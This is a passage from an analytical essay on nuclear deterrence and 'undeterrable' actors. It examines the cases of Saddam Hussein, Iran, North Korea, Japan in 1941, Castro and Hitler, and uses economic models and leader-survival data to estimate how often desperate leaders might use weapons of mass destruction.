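In *The Threatening Storm* (2002), Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, made the most careful case that Saddam Hussein was undeterrable. Elsewhere he called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal", meaning that Saddam did not want to die but misjudged his chances and ignored the possibility of disaster. On this view, Saddam was reckless rather than apocalyptic. He had attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and both wars went terribly for him. Pollack expected a nuclear-armed Saddam to think himself safe from the United States and attack his neighbours again.

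The political scientists Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. They argued that Saddam had started both wars when his victim looked weak and he had reason to expect little opposition. Before he invaded Kuwait, for instance, American diplomats gave him no clear warning that the United States would fight. On this view, nobody had seriously tried deterrence in 1990, so it had not failed. In Prospect's *An unnecessary war* (2003) they called the claim that Saddam was undeterrable the "trump card" of those who wanted a preventive war, and in *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box* (2003) they maintained that containment had worked and could continue to work. The New York Review of Books review of Pollack's book rejected the comparison of Saddam with Hitler because Britain and France had little capacity to deter anyone in 1938,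 whereas the United States could destroy an adversary at one blow.

The best evidence for their side is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, neither of whom could retaliate with chemical weapons. It did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. Shortly before the fighting, Secretary of State James Baker handed the Iraqi foreign minister a letter from President George H. W. Bush threatening a "terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately implied that the United States might answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

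The same letter failed to protect the oil fields, since Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam may have concluded that nobody would use nuclear weapons over burning oil. He may have held back his chemical weapons partly because the coalition controlled the air, advanced quickly and had protective equipment, so a chemical attack might have achieved little. If so, he was deterred by denial as well as by the threat of punishment.

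Saddam Hussein had prepared to use chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. In a recording from January 1991, published by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, he asks his officials to make sure that chemical and biological warheads are ready, and names Saudi and Israeli cities as targets. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that Iraq had not used such weapons in 1991 because its sovereignty was not under threat. If that was true, the threat of retaliation deterred him while he still had a state to lose, but it might not have done so if the coalition had gone on to Baghdad to overthrow him.

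Saddam was less cautious with Israel. Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israeli cities during the war, although Israel was widely assumed to have nuclear weapons. He wanted Israel to strike back, because that might have driven the Arab states out of the coalition. Like the terrorists who hope for a brutal response, he was inviting retaliation, so threatening a limited strike would only have encouraged him. But he used only conventional warheads, staying below the level of attack that might have brought a nuclear reply.

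The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave historians access to Saddam Hussein's private conversations. Brands (2011), in *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program*, describes a meeting of senior Baathists on 27 March 1979, a few months before Saddam became president. He told them that Iraq should get a nuclear weapon from the Soviet Union and use it to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats. The Arabs could then, he said, fight a "patient war" with conventional forces and slowly win back the land they had lost in 1967, drowning the enemy in "rivers of blood".

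So Saddam understood deterrence well and planned to exploit it. In the inequality, he wanted a bomb to lower r, the chance that Israel would retaliate with nuclear weapons against a conventional attack. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that his thinking gives good reason for "both pessimism and alarm", even though he never got the weapon. This danger differs from the one that "undeterrable" suggests, because a ruler who would never use a nuclear weapon first may still start a large war under its protection, and that war could escalate. The plan was also a dreadful gamble, since it assumed that Israel would lose territory metre by metre without using its own bombs, and this supports Pollack's view of Saddam's judgement.

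Mearsheimer and Walt were right about the policy, however. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003. Bombing, inspections and sanctions had contained Saddam Hussein, who had wanted such weapons for decades.

### Iran

In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that mutual assured destruction, which had kept the peace with the Soviet Union, might not work on Iran, because some of its leaders, including President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, believed that the end of the world was near and that they would go to heaven. For people with this mindset, he wrote, mutual destruction was "not a constraint; it is an inducement". He thought that they might attack Israel on 22 August, a date of religious significance that year, though he called this far from certain. No attack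 came that day, but this is weak evidence against his argument because Iran had no nuclear weapon.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012). He argued that Iran's ruling ayatollahs were "perfectly sane" and wanted to survive, whatever their rhetoric. Among other examples, he cited Iran's threat in early 2012 to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. Iran left the strait open, in Waltz's view because it feared a devastating American response.

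Iran's earlier history mostly supports Waltz. In its war with Iraq in the 1980s, the government praised martyrdom and sent boys to the front, but in 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison, because he feared losing much more. The government was willing to sacrifice its soldiers but not its own survival. The timeline in ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026) shows the same sensitivity to costs. Iran suspended uranium enrichment under international pressure in 2003, resumed it in 2006, and accepted limits in 2015 in return for the lifting of sanctions. When President Trump withdrew from that agreement in May 2018, Iran waited exactly a year before it began to back away. In 2022 an adviser to the supreme leader said that Iran could build a bomb but had not decided to, and a government that wanted mutual destruction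 would have had little reason to stop there.

Iran has also usually limited its response when attacked. After an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran warned the Iraqi government and then fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was partly luck that nobody died, since more than a hundred Americans suffered brain injuries. That night the Revolutionary Guard, bracing for a counterattack, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The mistake shows that Iran's forces feared retaliation and that such fear can cause a disaster.

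Iran's attacks on Israel are harder to interpret as restraint. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones, and it attacked again in October. Israel and its partners intercepted most of them, and we do not know how many deaths Iran's leaders expected. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several of the country's top commanders, and Iran replied with hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities. When the United States joined the bombing on 22 June, Iran gave advance warning and then fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. A ceasefire followed the next day. Iran hit back hard at Israel but only symbolically at the United States, which it thought too dangerous to fight.

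The war of 2026, which the United States and Israel have fought against Iran for nine months, is a much harder test. This time Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In June the two sides reached an interim deal to reopen it. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Attacks continued, and ten days later RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say* reported another agreement to stop them. At the beginning of December the strait was closed again and the American navy was blockading Iran's ports. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the speaker of Iran's parliament said nobody would export oil from the Persian Gulf if Iran could not, and that Iran would reopen the strait only if the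 Americans lifted the blockade. A commander said that plans to break the blockade were "fully operational".

Waltz's example therefore now counts against him, but it does not support Lewis either. In 2012 closing the strait would have brought on an American attack. By 2026 the attack had already happened, so the threat no longer gave Iran a reason to hold back. Iran was behaving like the desperate actor, whose Q has fallen so far that a dangerous act looks better than waiting. Its leaders have also kept saying what they want in return, which someone who welcomed destruction would not do. This could change if the war goes on. IBC World News' *Trump delays decision on new Iran strikes* reports that Trump will wait until after 1 January to decide what to do next, while Israel presses for more bombing.

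Trump said on 20 November that the Iranians are "crazy" and "cannot be allowed to have a nuclear weapon", according to JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026). At the same press conference he said he wanted a real deal with them, and he has since praised the blockade as an effective way to pressure them. Both approaches depend on an opponent who weighs consequences. Vice President Vance predicted that a nuclear Iran would use its weapon as leverage or kill thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of people. Only the second prediction requires an undeterrable government, and the first is close to what Saddam had in mind.

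Manara Magazine's *Israel, Iran and Nuclear War Part II* (2026) recommends that Israel reveal selected parts of its nuclear doctrine to deter rational attackers, and treats irrational enemies as a separate problem. Iran has so far behaved like a rational actor. But it has never had a nuclear weapon, so the most important claim, that a nuclear-armed Iran could be deterred, is untested.

### North Korea

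Record (2003) pointed out that North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme than Iraq, and that its leader, Kim Jong Il, was if anything less predictable than Saddam. In June 2006 two former Pentagon officials, Ashton Carter and William Perry, urged President Bush to destroy a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad. They argued that the United States should not let a hostile nuclear state perfect a missile that could reach American soil. North Korea tested its first bomb that October. In August 2017, when it was close to having a missile with that range, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice argued in the *New York Times* that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated thousands of Soviet ones. An interviewer put her argument to H. R. McMaster, then Trump's national security adviser, who asked how classical deterrence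 theory could apply to a regime so brutal to its own people.

McMaster's question has a fairly good answer. Stalin and Mao were as brutal as the Kims, and neither used nuclear weapons. A dictator who kills his subjects to stay in power evidently values his rule, so others have something to threaten. North Korea's 2022 law provides for a nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its leadership, which suggests that the weapons exist to protect that leadership.

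North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and has never used a nuclear weapon in war, but acquiring the bomb did not make it peaceful. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. International investigators blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. That November North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. In 2017 its agents murdered Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport with the nerve agent VX. It also helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. The United States never punished North Korea militarily for any of this.

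These attacks do not clearly show that the bomb emboldened North Korea, which had done worse before it had one. In 1983 its agents killed 21 people in Rangoon while trying to assassinate South Korea's president, and in 1987 they blew up a South Korean airliner with 115 people on board. In both periods, North Korea attacked when it could expect to get away with it. In August 2017, after Trump had promised "fire and fury", it threatened to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory. Kim then announced that he would watch the Americans a little longer, and North Korea never fired the missiles. He may have been deterred or simply bluffing from the start.

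Twenty years of this is good evidence that the Kims are not apocalyptic. It is weaker evidence that they are not reckless, since a reckless ruler may behave sensibly until he misjudges a crisis. We can infer very little from it about what Kim would do if he thought he was about to lose everything.

### What can four governments show?

None of the four governments has used nuclear weapons, but only China and North Korea have had them. With no use in two cases, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 78 per cent on the share of such governments that would use them. Counting the years they had the bomb instead, twelve under Mao and twenty under the Kims, gives an upper limit of about 9 per cent a year. These limits exclude only the most alarming predictions. The case that these governments were deterrable therefore depends on how they responded to particular threats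 and offers, including China in 1969, Iraq in 1991, and Iran in 2003 and 2015.

Like a quiet terrorist group, a government that has not attacked may never have wanted to. Its restraint is also weaker evidence that it can be deterred if it was never seriously tempted. Suppose we initially thought that a new nuclear government had a 10 per cent chance of being undeterrable, and that an undeterrable one would have an 80 per cent chance of attacking within twenty years. After twenty years without an attack, the chance that it is undeterrable falls to about 2 per cent. If an undeterrable government would attack only in a rare kind of crisis, and so had a 20 per cent chance of attacking in that time, the chance that it is undeterrable falls only to about 8 per cent.

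Preventive war makes the record even thinner, because it removes the governments that might have tested the claim. The invaders of Iraq found no bomb, and nobody can now find out what Saddam would have done with one. Someone who believes he was undeterrable can still say that the invasion prevented a catastrophe, and no later event can refute this.

The claim that rogue regimes are undeterrable strengthens the case for preventive war. Suppose that such a war would kill 200,000 people, roughly the number of civilians whose violent deaths the Iraq Body Count project has recorded since 2003, and that a nuclear attack would kill two million. The war saves lives on average only if the chance of a nuclear attack without it is above 10 per cent. If the war prevents only half of such attacks, for instance because the enemy rebuilds in secret, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. An estimate that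 high is hard to defend if the enemy government fears retaliation, but looks reasonable if it is undeterrable. In the dispute over Iraq, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage went further and said that Iraq's drive for weapons of mass destruction made their use against the United States inevitable. Record observed that this infers the intention to use a weapon from mere possession of it.

The label has also changed when the government's conduct had not. Early in 2000 Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that weapons of mass destruction would be useless to rogue states, because using them would bring "national obliteration". By 2002 she was arguing for war against Iraq. Saddam was no different, but the attacks of 11 September had made Americans less willing to accept risk. Record also noted that the Bush administration treated North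 Korea far more mildly than Iraq, though North Korea was the more advanced case. Origins, a history magazine, argues that Mao's China and North Korea both made useful villains for American policy.

Scholars disagree about whether the stated reason for invading Iraq was the real one. Two contributors to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, argue that the United States invaded mainly to prevent a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. It could have had this motive even if Saddam was deterrable, because a cautious Iraq with a nuclear bomb would still have been much harder to coerce.

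Calling a government undeterrable can help make it so. Schelling thought a threat had to come with a promise of safety for complying, and the label leaves no room for that promise. It also gives the government's leaders a stronger reason to get the bomb. After its test in January 2016, North Korea's state news agency cited Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who had both given up their nuclear programmes and then lost power. Treating a few governments as undeterrable may therefore increase the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, which is the subject of the argument's first premise.

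## What do leaders do when they have nothing left to lose?

Any leader can become desperate if Q, the payoff he expects from holding back, falls far enough. Economists have studied the same problem in polluters, thieves and failing banks, and their models help explain how leaders behave when they are losing a war.

### Punishments that can no longer hurt

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he cannot pay the damages a court awards against him. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. For the same reason, a power company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. In the inequality, L can never exceed what the actor still has to lose.

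Such people also take too little care. Suppose a factory owner with $30,000 could pay $2,000 for a safety device that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 5 per cent. The device would prevent $5,000 of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But the owner can lose at most $30,000, so the device saves him only $1,500 on average, and he doesn't buy it. The threat of liability would persuade him only if he had more than $40,000, so a person can become undeterrable while he still has quite a lot to lose.

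The same penalty deters more people if it spares those who comply. Under a negligence rule, an owner who has bought the device owes nothing even if an accident happens. Buying it removes a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. That is worth $3,000 to an owner with $30,000, so he pays the $2,000 for the device. Anyone with more than $20,000 would do the same. Schelling's promise of safety for those who comply works the same way.

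Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, considers people who already expect the highest penalty. If the state executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, an assailant has no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars may as well take $5,000. Both cases lack marginal deterrence, the extra deterrence that comes from punishing a worse crime more heavily. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people also weakens marginal deterrence, since someone who expects punishment anyway gains less by obeying the law. A ruler who is sure that his enemies will overthrow him for what he has already done is in the thief's position, because they have no heavier penalty left to deter him from using a nuclear weapon.

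Marginal deterrence rarely disappears entirely, however. Stigler notes that the state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, so a thief who takes $5,000 is more likely to lose his hand than one who takes less. As long as punishment is uncertain, committing a worse crime can make it more likely. A ruler with a fair chance of escape still has a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would lead every country to pursue him.

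Desperate people may also prefer long odds. The owners of a failing bank have already lost their stake, so they have an incentive to lend the depositors' money to risky projects. If the projects succeed, the bank survives, and if they fail, the depositors or the taxpayers bear the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies the idea to heads of government, who usually know far more than their voters about how a foreign intervention is going. A leader who will lose office if he admits failure has a reason to keep fighting a war that he will probably lose, because victory might keep him in office and he would lose office after a small defeat anyway.

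### Leaders who are losing a war

Not every losing leader is in this position. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall between the two. He argues that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a leader values keeping power at 0, losing it at −10, and losing it with further punishment at −50. Suppose also that a dictator stays in power after a moderate defeat, a democratic leader only loses office, and any leader who suffers a disastrous defeat loses power and is punished further. A leader who fights on has a 15 per cent chance of keeping power and an 85 per cent chance of disastrous defeat.

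| Regime | Accept a moderate defeat | Fight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 0 | −42.5 | Accept |
| Democracy | −10 | −42.5 | Accept |
| Mixed regime | −50 | −42.5 | Fight on |

The democratic leader would fight on only if the chance of rescue were above 80 per cent, whereas the leader of the mixed regime would fight on at any chance above zero. The table leaves out soldiers' lives, and a leader who cared about them would settle sooner.

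The record of past wars fits this account. Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime was losing. He also thinks that leaders' fears about their own fate explain why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after realising they were losing. Those fears were reasonable, since by the end of 1918 the Kaiser was in exile in the Netherlands and the Bolsheviks had shot the Tsar. Still, a regime's type is only a rough guide to what its leader feared, and mixed regimes may fight long wars for other reasons.

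Goemans later measured how dangerous it is to lose power, using data he collected for *Which Way Out?* (2008) on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries who held office between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left office according to their country's rules, 8 per cent suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 80 per cent of those who fell to a coup, a revolt, an assassin or a foreign army. About 41 per cent of this second group went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent died. Defeat in a war or an international crisis made a violent removal more likely, but had no significant effect on a leader's chance of leaving office by the rules.

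Fear of violent removal may also lead leaders to start wars. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, faced a collapsing economy and a mutiny in his army. He sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of the mutineers, and the invasion became a war. Goemans argues that a leader who fears violent removal has little left to lose and can get rid of rivals by sending them to the front. In his data, leaders who started a conflict faced a lower risk of violent removal than leaders at peace. He concedes that he did not model how leaders choose to go to war, so the lower risk may partly reflect existing differences between leaders who start conflicts and those who don't.

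### Exile, and why Gaddafi stayed

Amin's gamble failed, and in 1979 Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels marched on his capital. He fled rather than make a last stand, and later settled in Saudi Arabia, where he lived until his death in 2003. Exile gave him a tolerable Q when he would otherwise have had none. Many dictators used to accept offers of exile. *The Justice Dilemma*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, also cites Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, who left for Hawaii and the French Riviera in 1986.

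Muammar Gaddafi had a similar choice in 2011, when rebels supported by NATO aircraft were winning Libya's civil war. Several governments were open to giving him refuge, but he fought on until rebels captured and killed him that October. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest in June, so a host country might later have handed him over. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that leaders who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at about the same rate as other leaders. Since courts began to arrest former rulers abroad, they have been about six times less likely than other leaders to go into exile.

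Gaddafi might have stayed anyway. In February, before any warrant existed, he had promised to die in Libya as a martyr. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* groups him with Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the leaders who clung to power, but Assad eventually fled to Moscow in December 2024. He left when his army had collapsed and he had a host who was unlikely to surrender him, which fits the theory better than Gaddafi's death does.

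Research on civil wars supports the same conclusion. In *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2015), the political scientist Alyssa Prorok studied a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. She found that leaders who bore responsibility for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to fight to an extreme outcome. They were also more likely to be punished if the war went badly. Prorok recommends that negotiators address leaders' personal safety as well as the political issues. She also thinks the best time for a settlement is after a new leader who did not start the war has taken over.

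Offering leaders safety has a real drawback, because it can weaken the deterrent effect of prosecution. Krcmaric's *The Justice Dilemma* argues that international prosecution deters atrocities as well as prolonging conflicts. The threat of prison may stop a ruler from committing his first massacre, but once he has committed it, there is less left to threaten him with. If his next crime could be a nuclear attack, letting him live safely in exile might be justified, though it is hard to say so to his victims.

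Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme in 2003, but he still had about ten tonnes of mustard gas awaiting destruction when the war began. He did not use it. Most of the gas was in storage containers rather than shells, and an attack would have brought even more foreign intervention while he still hoped to win. His case is good evidence that a cornered leader may refuse to give up, but not that he will use every weapon he has.

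### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the most important case of a government that went to war because it thought peace would ruin the country. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets, a measure that soon became an oil embargo. Japan had been buying roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last about two years at most. The American government would not sell it oil again until it withdrew its troops.

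Japan's leaders discussed the odds openly. In September the chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, compared the country to a patient who would slowly die without an operation and might survive a dangerous one. In November, a month before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within a few years if it did nothing. The navy expected to do well at first but could not say how it would win a long war.

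In this case, Q in the inequality is low. The embargo made waiting much worse, though it did not make war more attractive in itself. Each month of delay used up more oil, so the economic pressure meant to restrain Japan gave its leaders a reason to attack soon.

But Japan was not facing destruction in 1941. It could have got its oil back by giving up its war in China and much of its empire, and it would probably have remained an independent country. Its leaders counted this as ruin because they valued the empire so highly, and because the army had told them for years that retreat was unthinkable. They may also have feared their own officers. Soldiers had murdered several politicians in the 1930s, and Emperor Hirohito said after the war that vetoing the decision to fight would have led to a violent uprising. The claim served his interests, but it fits what Goemans found about leaders being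 violently removed after defeat.

Japan's leaders were reckless as well as desperate. They hoped that Germany would win in Europe and that the Americans would tire of fighting and offer terms. Instead, about three million Japanese people died, American bombers burned most of the country's big cities, and Japan lost its empire. A more accurate estimate of L might have stopped them even at the same Q. Desperate people have a motive to believe that a long shot will succeed, which may be why desperation and bad judgement so often appear together.

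### Castro in 1962 and Hitler in 1945

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack on Cuba within 24 to 72 hours (quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*). If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. In the JFK Library's translation, he called such an invasion the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution.

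Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike on the United States. Castro replied that he had meant only a response to an invasion, but the invasion he had in mind could have been entirely conventional. His argument was also partly about the Soviet Union's safety, since he thought a government willing to invade Cuba would also be willing to launch a nuclear attack. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, that he had known Cuba would be destroyed. In 2010 he told an American journalist that his advice had not been worth it.

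Castro's letter is alarming because its reasoning is so ordinary. He expected to lose his country and his life within days, and although he did not want the world to end, a nuclear war looked to him like a defence. His wishes did not decide the outcome, because Soviet officers controlled the nuclear weapons in Cuba and Khrushchev still had a great deal to lose.

The crisis ended with Kennedy's guarantee that neither the United States nor its allies would invade Cuba, as Khrushchev (1962) told Castro in his reply of 28 October, *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*. Castro was furious that nobody had consulted him, but the guarantee removed the situation in which he had recommended nuclear war. The United States kept its promise, and Castro died of natural causes in 2016.

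Adolf Hitler controlled a weapon of mass destruction in 1945 and didn't use it. German chemists had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin before the war, and a factory in Silesia had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents. Several Nazi leaders, including Joseph Goebbels, wanted to use gas as the front collapsed.

Deterrence is a plausible explanation for Hitler not using nerve agents in 1943 and 1944. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros wrongly told him that the Allies probably knew about nerve agents too. Churchill had also threatened to drop gas on German cities, and the Allies had thousands of bombers. The explanation is much weaker for the last months of the war, when Hitler no longer cared what happened to the German people. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways, and reportedly said that a people who had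 lost the war did not deserve to survive.

Hitler's government murdered people in gas chambers, which makes it hard to believe another common explanation, that he hated gas because he had been a victim of it in 1918. The practical obstacles were more serious. The Red Army had reached the tabun factory in February 1945, the German air force had little fuel, and the railways were breaking down. German troops also depended on horses, which are hard to protect against gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, sabotaged the demolition order and claimed at his trial that sensible officers had thought gas warfare insane and opposed it. He was defending himself, but officers who expected to survive the war had good reason not to commit another crime for Hitler.

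We can't tell how much each of these reasons contributed, but in each of them, Hitler had lost most of his means of causing harm by the time he had nothing left to lose. The protection this gives depends on the weapon. An army that is losing a war can no longer deliver thousands of tonnes of gas, but a ruler with a few hidden nuclear missiles might keep them until the end.

### "If we are going down"

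North Korea has tried to make sure that it would use its missiles in such a situation. A law passed in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law also allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership, even a conventional one, appears imminent. Nobody outside the country knows whether any machinery exists to make a launch automatic. Kim Jong Un may simply have ordered some officers to fire if they lose contact with him.

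The law is meant to deter an attack on Kim by convincing his enemies that they would face nuclear retaliation even if they killed him. South Korea has prepared since 2016 to strike the North's leaders in response to a nuclear attack, and it also plans to destroy North Korean missiles before they can be fired. Kim therefore has to worry that his enemies could kill him before he could retaliate. The law is also dangerous, because a false report of an attack on Kim, or a breakdown in communications during a crisis, might lead to a nuclear war that nobody had decided to start.

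The threats against North Korea create different incentives. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 said there was "no scenario in which the Kim regime could employ nuclear weapons and survive". This leaves Kim something to lose as long as he does not use them. A plan to kill him early in a conventional war removes that incentive, because he would then expect to die whether or not he used them. He would be like Stigler's thief, who loses his hand for stealing five dollars and so has no reason to stop there. In August 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, said that he respected the North's political system and would not try to absorb it. North Korea dismissed this, but if Kim came to believe it, his Q would rise.

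Leaders of other nuclear states have spoken in similar terms. In a Russian documentary in March 2018, Vladimir Putin said that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for the world, but asked why anyone would need a world without Russia in it. He was talking about retaliation for an attack that threatened to destroy Russia. In August 2025 Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, reportedly said at a dinner in Florida that if Pakistan thought it was going down, "we'll take half the world down with us". The Indian news site ThePrint reconstructed his words from the memories of guests, who were not allowed to record the speech. India called the remark nuclear sabre-rattling, and Pakistan's government accused India of twisting what Munir had said.

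Such remarks are poor evidence of what Putin and Munir would do, since they may be bargaining like Schelling's man on the porch. But both men threaten an act that they would have no reason to commit unless their countries faced ruin. Their enemies can largely avoid the danger by not pushing them that far, provided both sides agree on where the limit is.

### How often will someone be desperate?

Ruin depends on circumstances, so it can strike any capable actor in any year, and choosing sane and cautious leaders does not prevent it. Goemans's data allow a rough estimate of how often leaders face the relevant kind of ruin. They contain 10,938 yearly observations of leaders in office, and 4 to 5 per cent of these ended in a violent removal. Their own soldiers or citizens removed most of these leaders, and a nuclear weapon is nearly useless against such opponents. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew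 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in 1999, and the country's nuclear weapons did not help Sharif. Foreign forces removed 43 leaders, about one for every 250 years in office.

Nuclear weapons make invasion much less likely, and nuclear-armed leaders might face overthrow from abroad at a tenth of this rate, or 0.04 per cent a year. No foreign army has ever removed the leader of a nuclear state, but the figure is still a guess, as is the assumption that half of the leaders facing overthrow would use their weapons. If both are right, the chance of at least one such use in fifty years would be about 9 per cent with nine nuclear states and 26 per cent with thirty.

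The estimate could be too low for new nuclear states. They would probably be weaker than the United States or China and have more dangerous neighbours, so they would come close to ruin more often. They might also have a few vulnerable missiles, which they would have to use early or lose. The estimate could also be too high, because many of the 43 removals must date from the Second World War and its aftermath, and conquest has been rarer since.

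That clustering also matters for the argument's Independence premise. A great war can ruin several governments within a few months, as in 1918 and 1945. If they all had nuclear weapons, they would all become desperate at about the same time, so the first nuclear attack might well be followed by others.

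## Does gaining the capability filter out the undeterrable?

Sotos's estimate of the danger fell when he assumed that ending civilization takes a fortune, but only because he counted fewer people. He gave billionaires and scientists the same annual hazard. A weapon that only a government can build may also attract a different kind of owner from one that a student can make. Under the argument's third premise, No Filter, the kind of weapon makes no difference, because undeterrable people are as common among those who gain the means of mass destruction as among everyone else.

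Gaining the capability may filter out some undeterrable people. They may be worse than others at getting catastrophic weapons, and those who do get them may acquire something to lose along the way.

### Why a great weapon might be a filter

The first atomic bombs cost the United States about $2 billion, and the project employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Later programmes were smaller, but each needed a government that could pay for factories, protect them and stick to the plan for years. Waltz argued in a 1981 paper on nuclear proliferation that unstable governments seldom manage this, because their leaders are busy with immediate problems. Apocalyptic groups may also struggle to stick to a plan. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it kept dropping one project for another.

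If plotters had a 20 per cent chance each year of giving up, dying or going to prison, only 11 per cent would finish a ten-year project, compared with 64 per cent for a two-year one. Needing accomplices makes success even less likely. Scientists in a state weapons laboratory have a legal job and usually believe they are serving their country, but a man who wants to kill millions has to hope that nobody he recruits will call the police. If he needs 20 helpers and each has a 10 per cent chance of informing on him, the chance that none of them does is 12 per cent.

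A ruler who gets the bomb has a state, an army and usually a comfortable life. Waltz held that rulers want a country to rule, so they will not risk it by using the bomb. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* he wrote that having nuclear weapons "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them". He argued that every new nuclear state had behaved like the old ones, however bad its reputation. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his debate with Scott Sagan, he expected even Iraq to be more cautious with nuclear weapons than without them. In 1979 Saddam Hussein planned to fight a long conventional war under the protection of a bomb, which suggests that Waltz was wrong about Iraq's caution, though he may have been right that Saddam would not have used the bomb first.

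### How much would a filter help?

The strength of the filter and the number of capable people both matter. At Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million, there are 8,000 in the world. If one person in 100,000 can cause a catastrophe, there are 80,000 capable people. If undeterrable people are as likely as others to gain the capability, we should expect 0.08 people to be both undeterrable and capable. The table compares this with cases where undeterrable people are a tenth as likely or ten times as likely as others to gain it.

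| Link between motive and capability | 80,000 capable people | 800,000 capable people | Everyone capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (a tenth as likely) | 0.008 | 0.08 | 8,000 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| Positive (ten times as likely) | 0.8 | 8 | 8,000 |

In the last column the link makes no difference, because nobody is left out. Bostrom's easy bomb belongs in that column.

A technology that makes a weapon easier to get can increase both the number of people capable of using it and the share of them who are undeterrable. Suppose ten times as many people become capable, and undeterrable people now acquire the capability as easily as anyone else. The expected number of capable undeterrable people then rises a hundredfold, from 0.008 to 0.8, and the chance that there is at least one rises from 0.8 per cent to 55 per cent.

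Whether undeterrable actors are less or more likely than others to gain the capability probably depends on the weapon. Ordinary governments want nuclear weapons to deter attacks, so most owners have ordinary motives. By contrast, the few people who set out to make a doomsday pathogen may be mostly undeterrable. But thousands of people learn the relevant biology to cure diseases, and among them any link between being undeterrable and having the capability is probably weak.

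### Sagan's reply to Waltz

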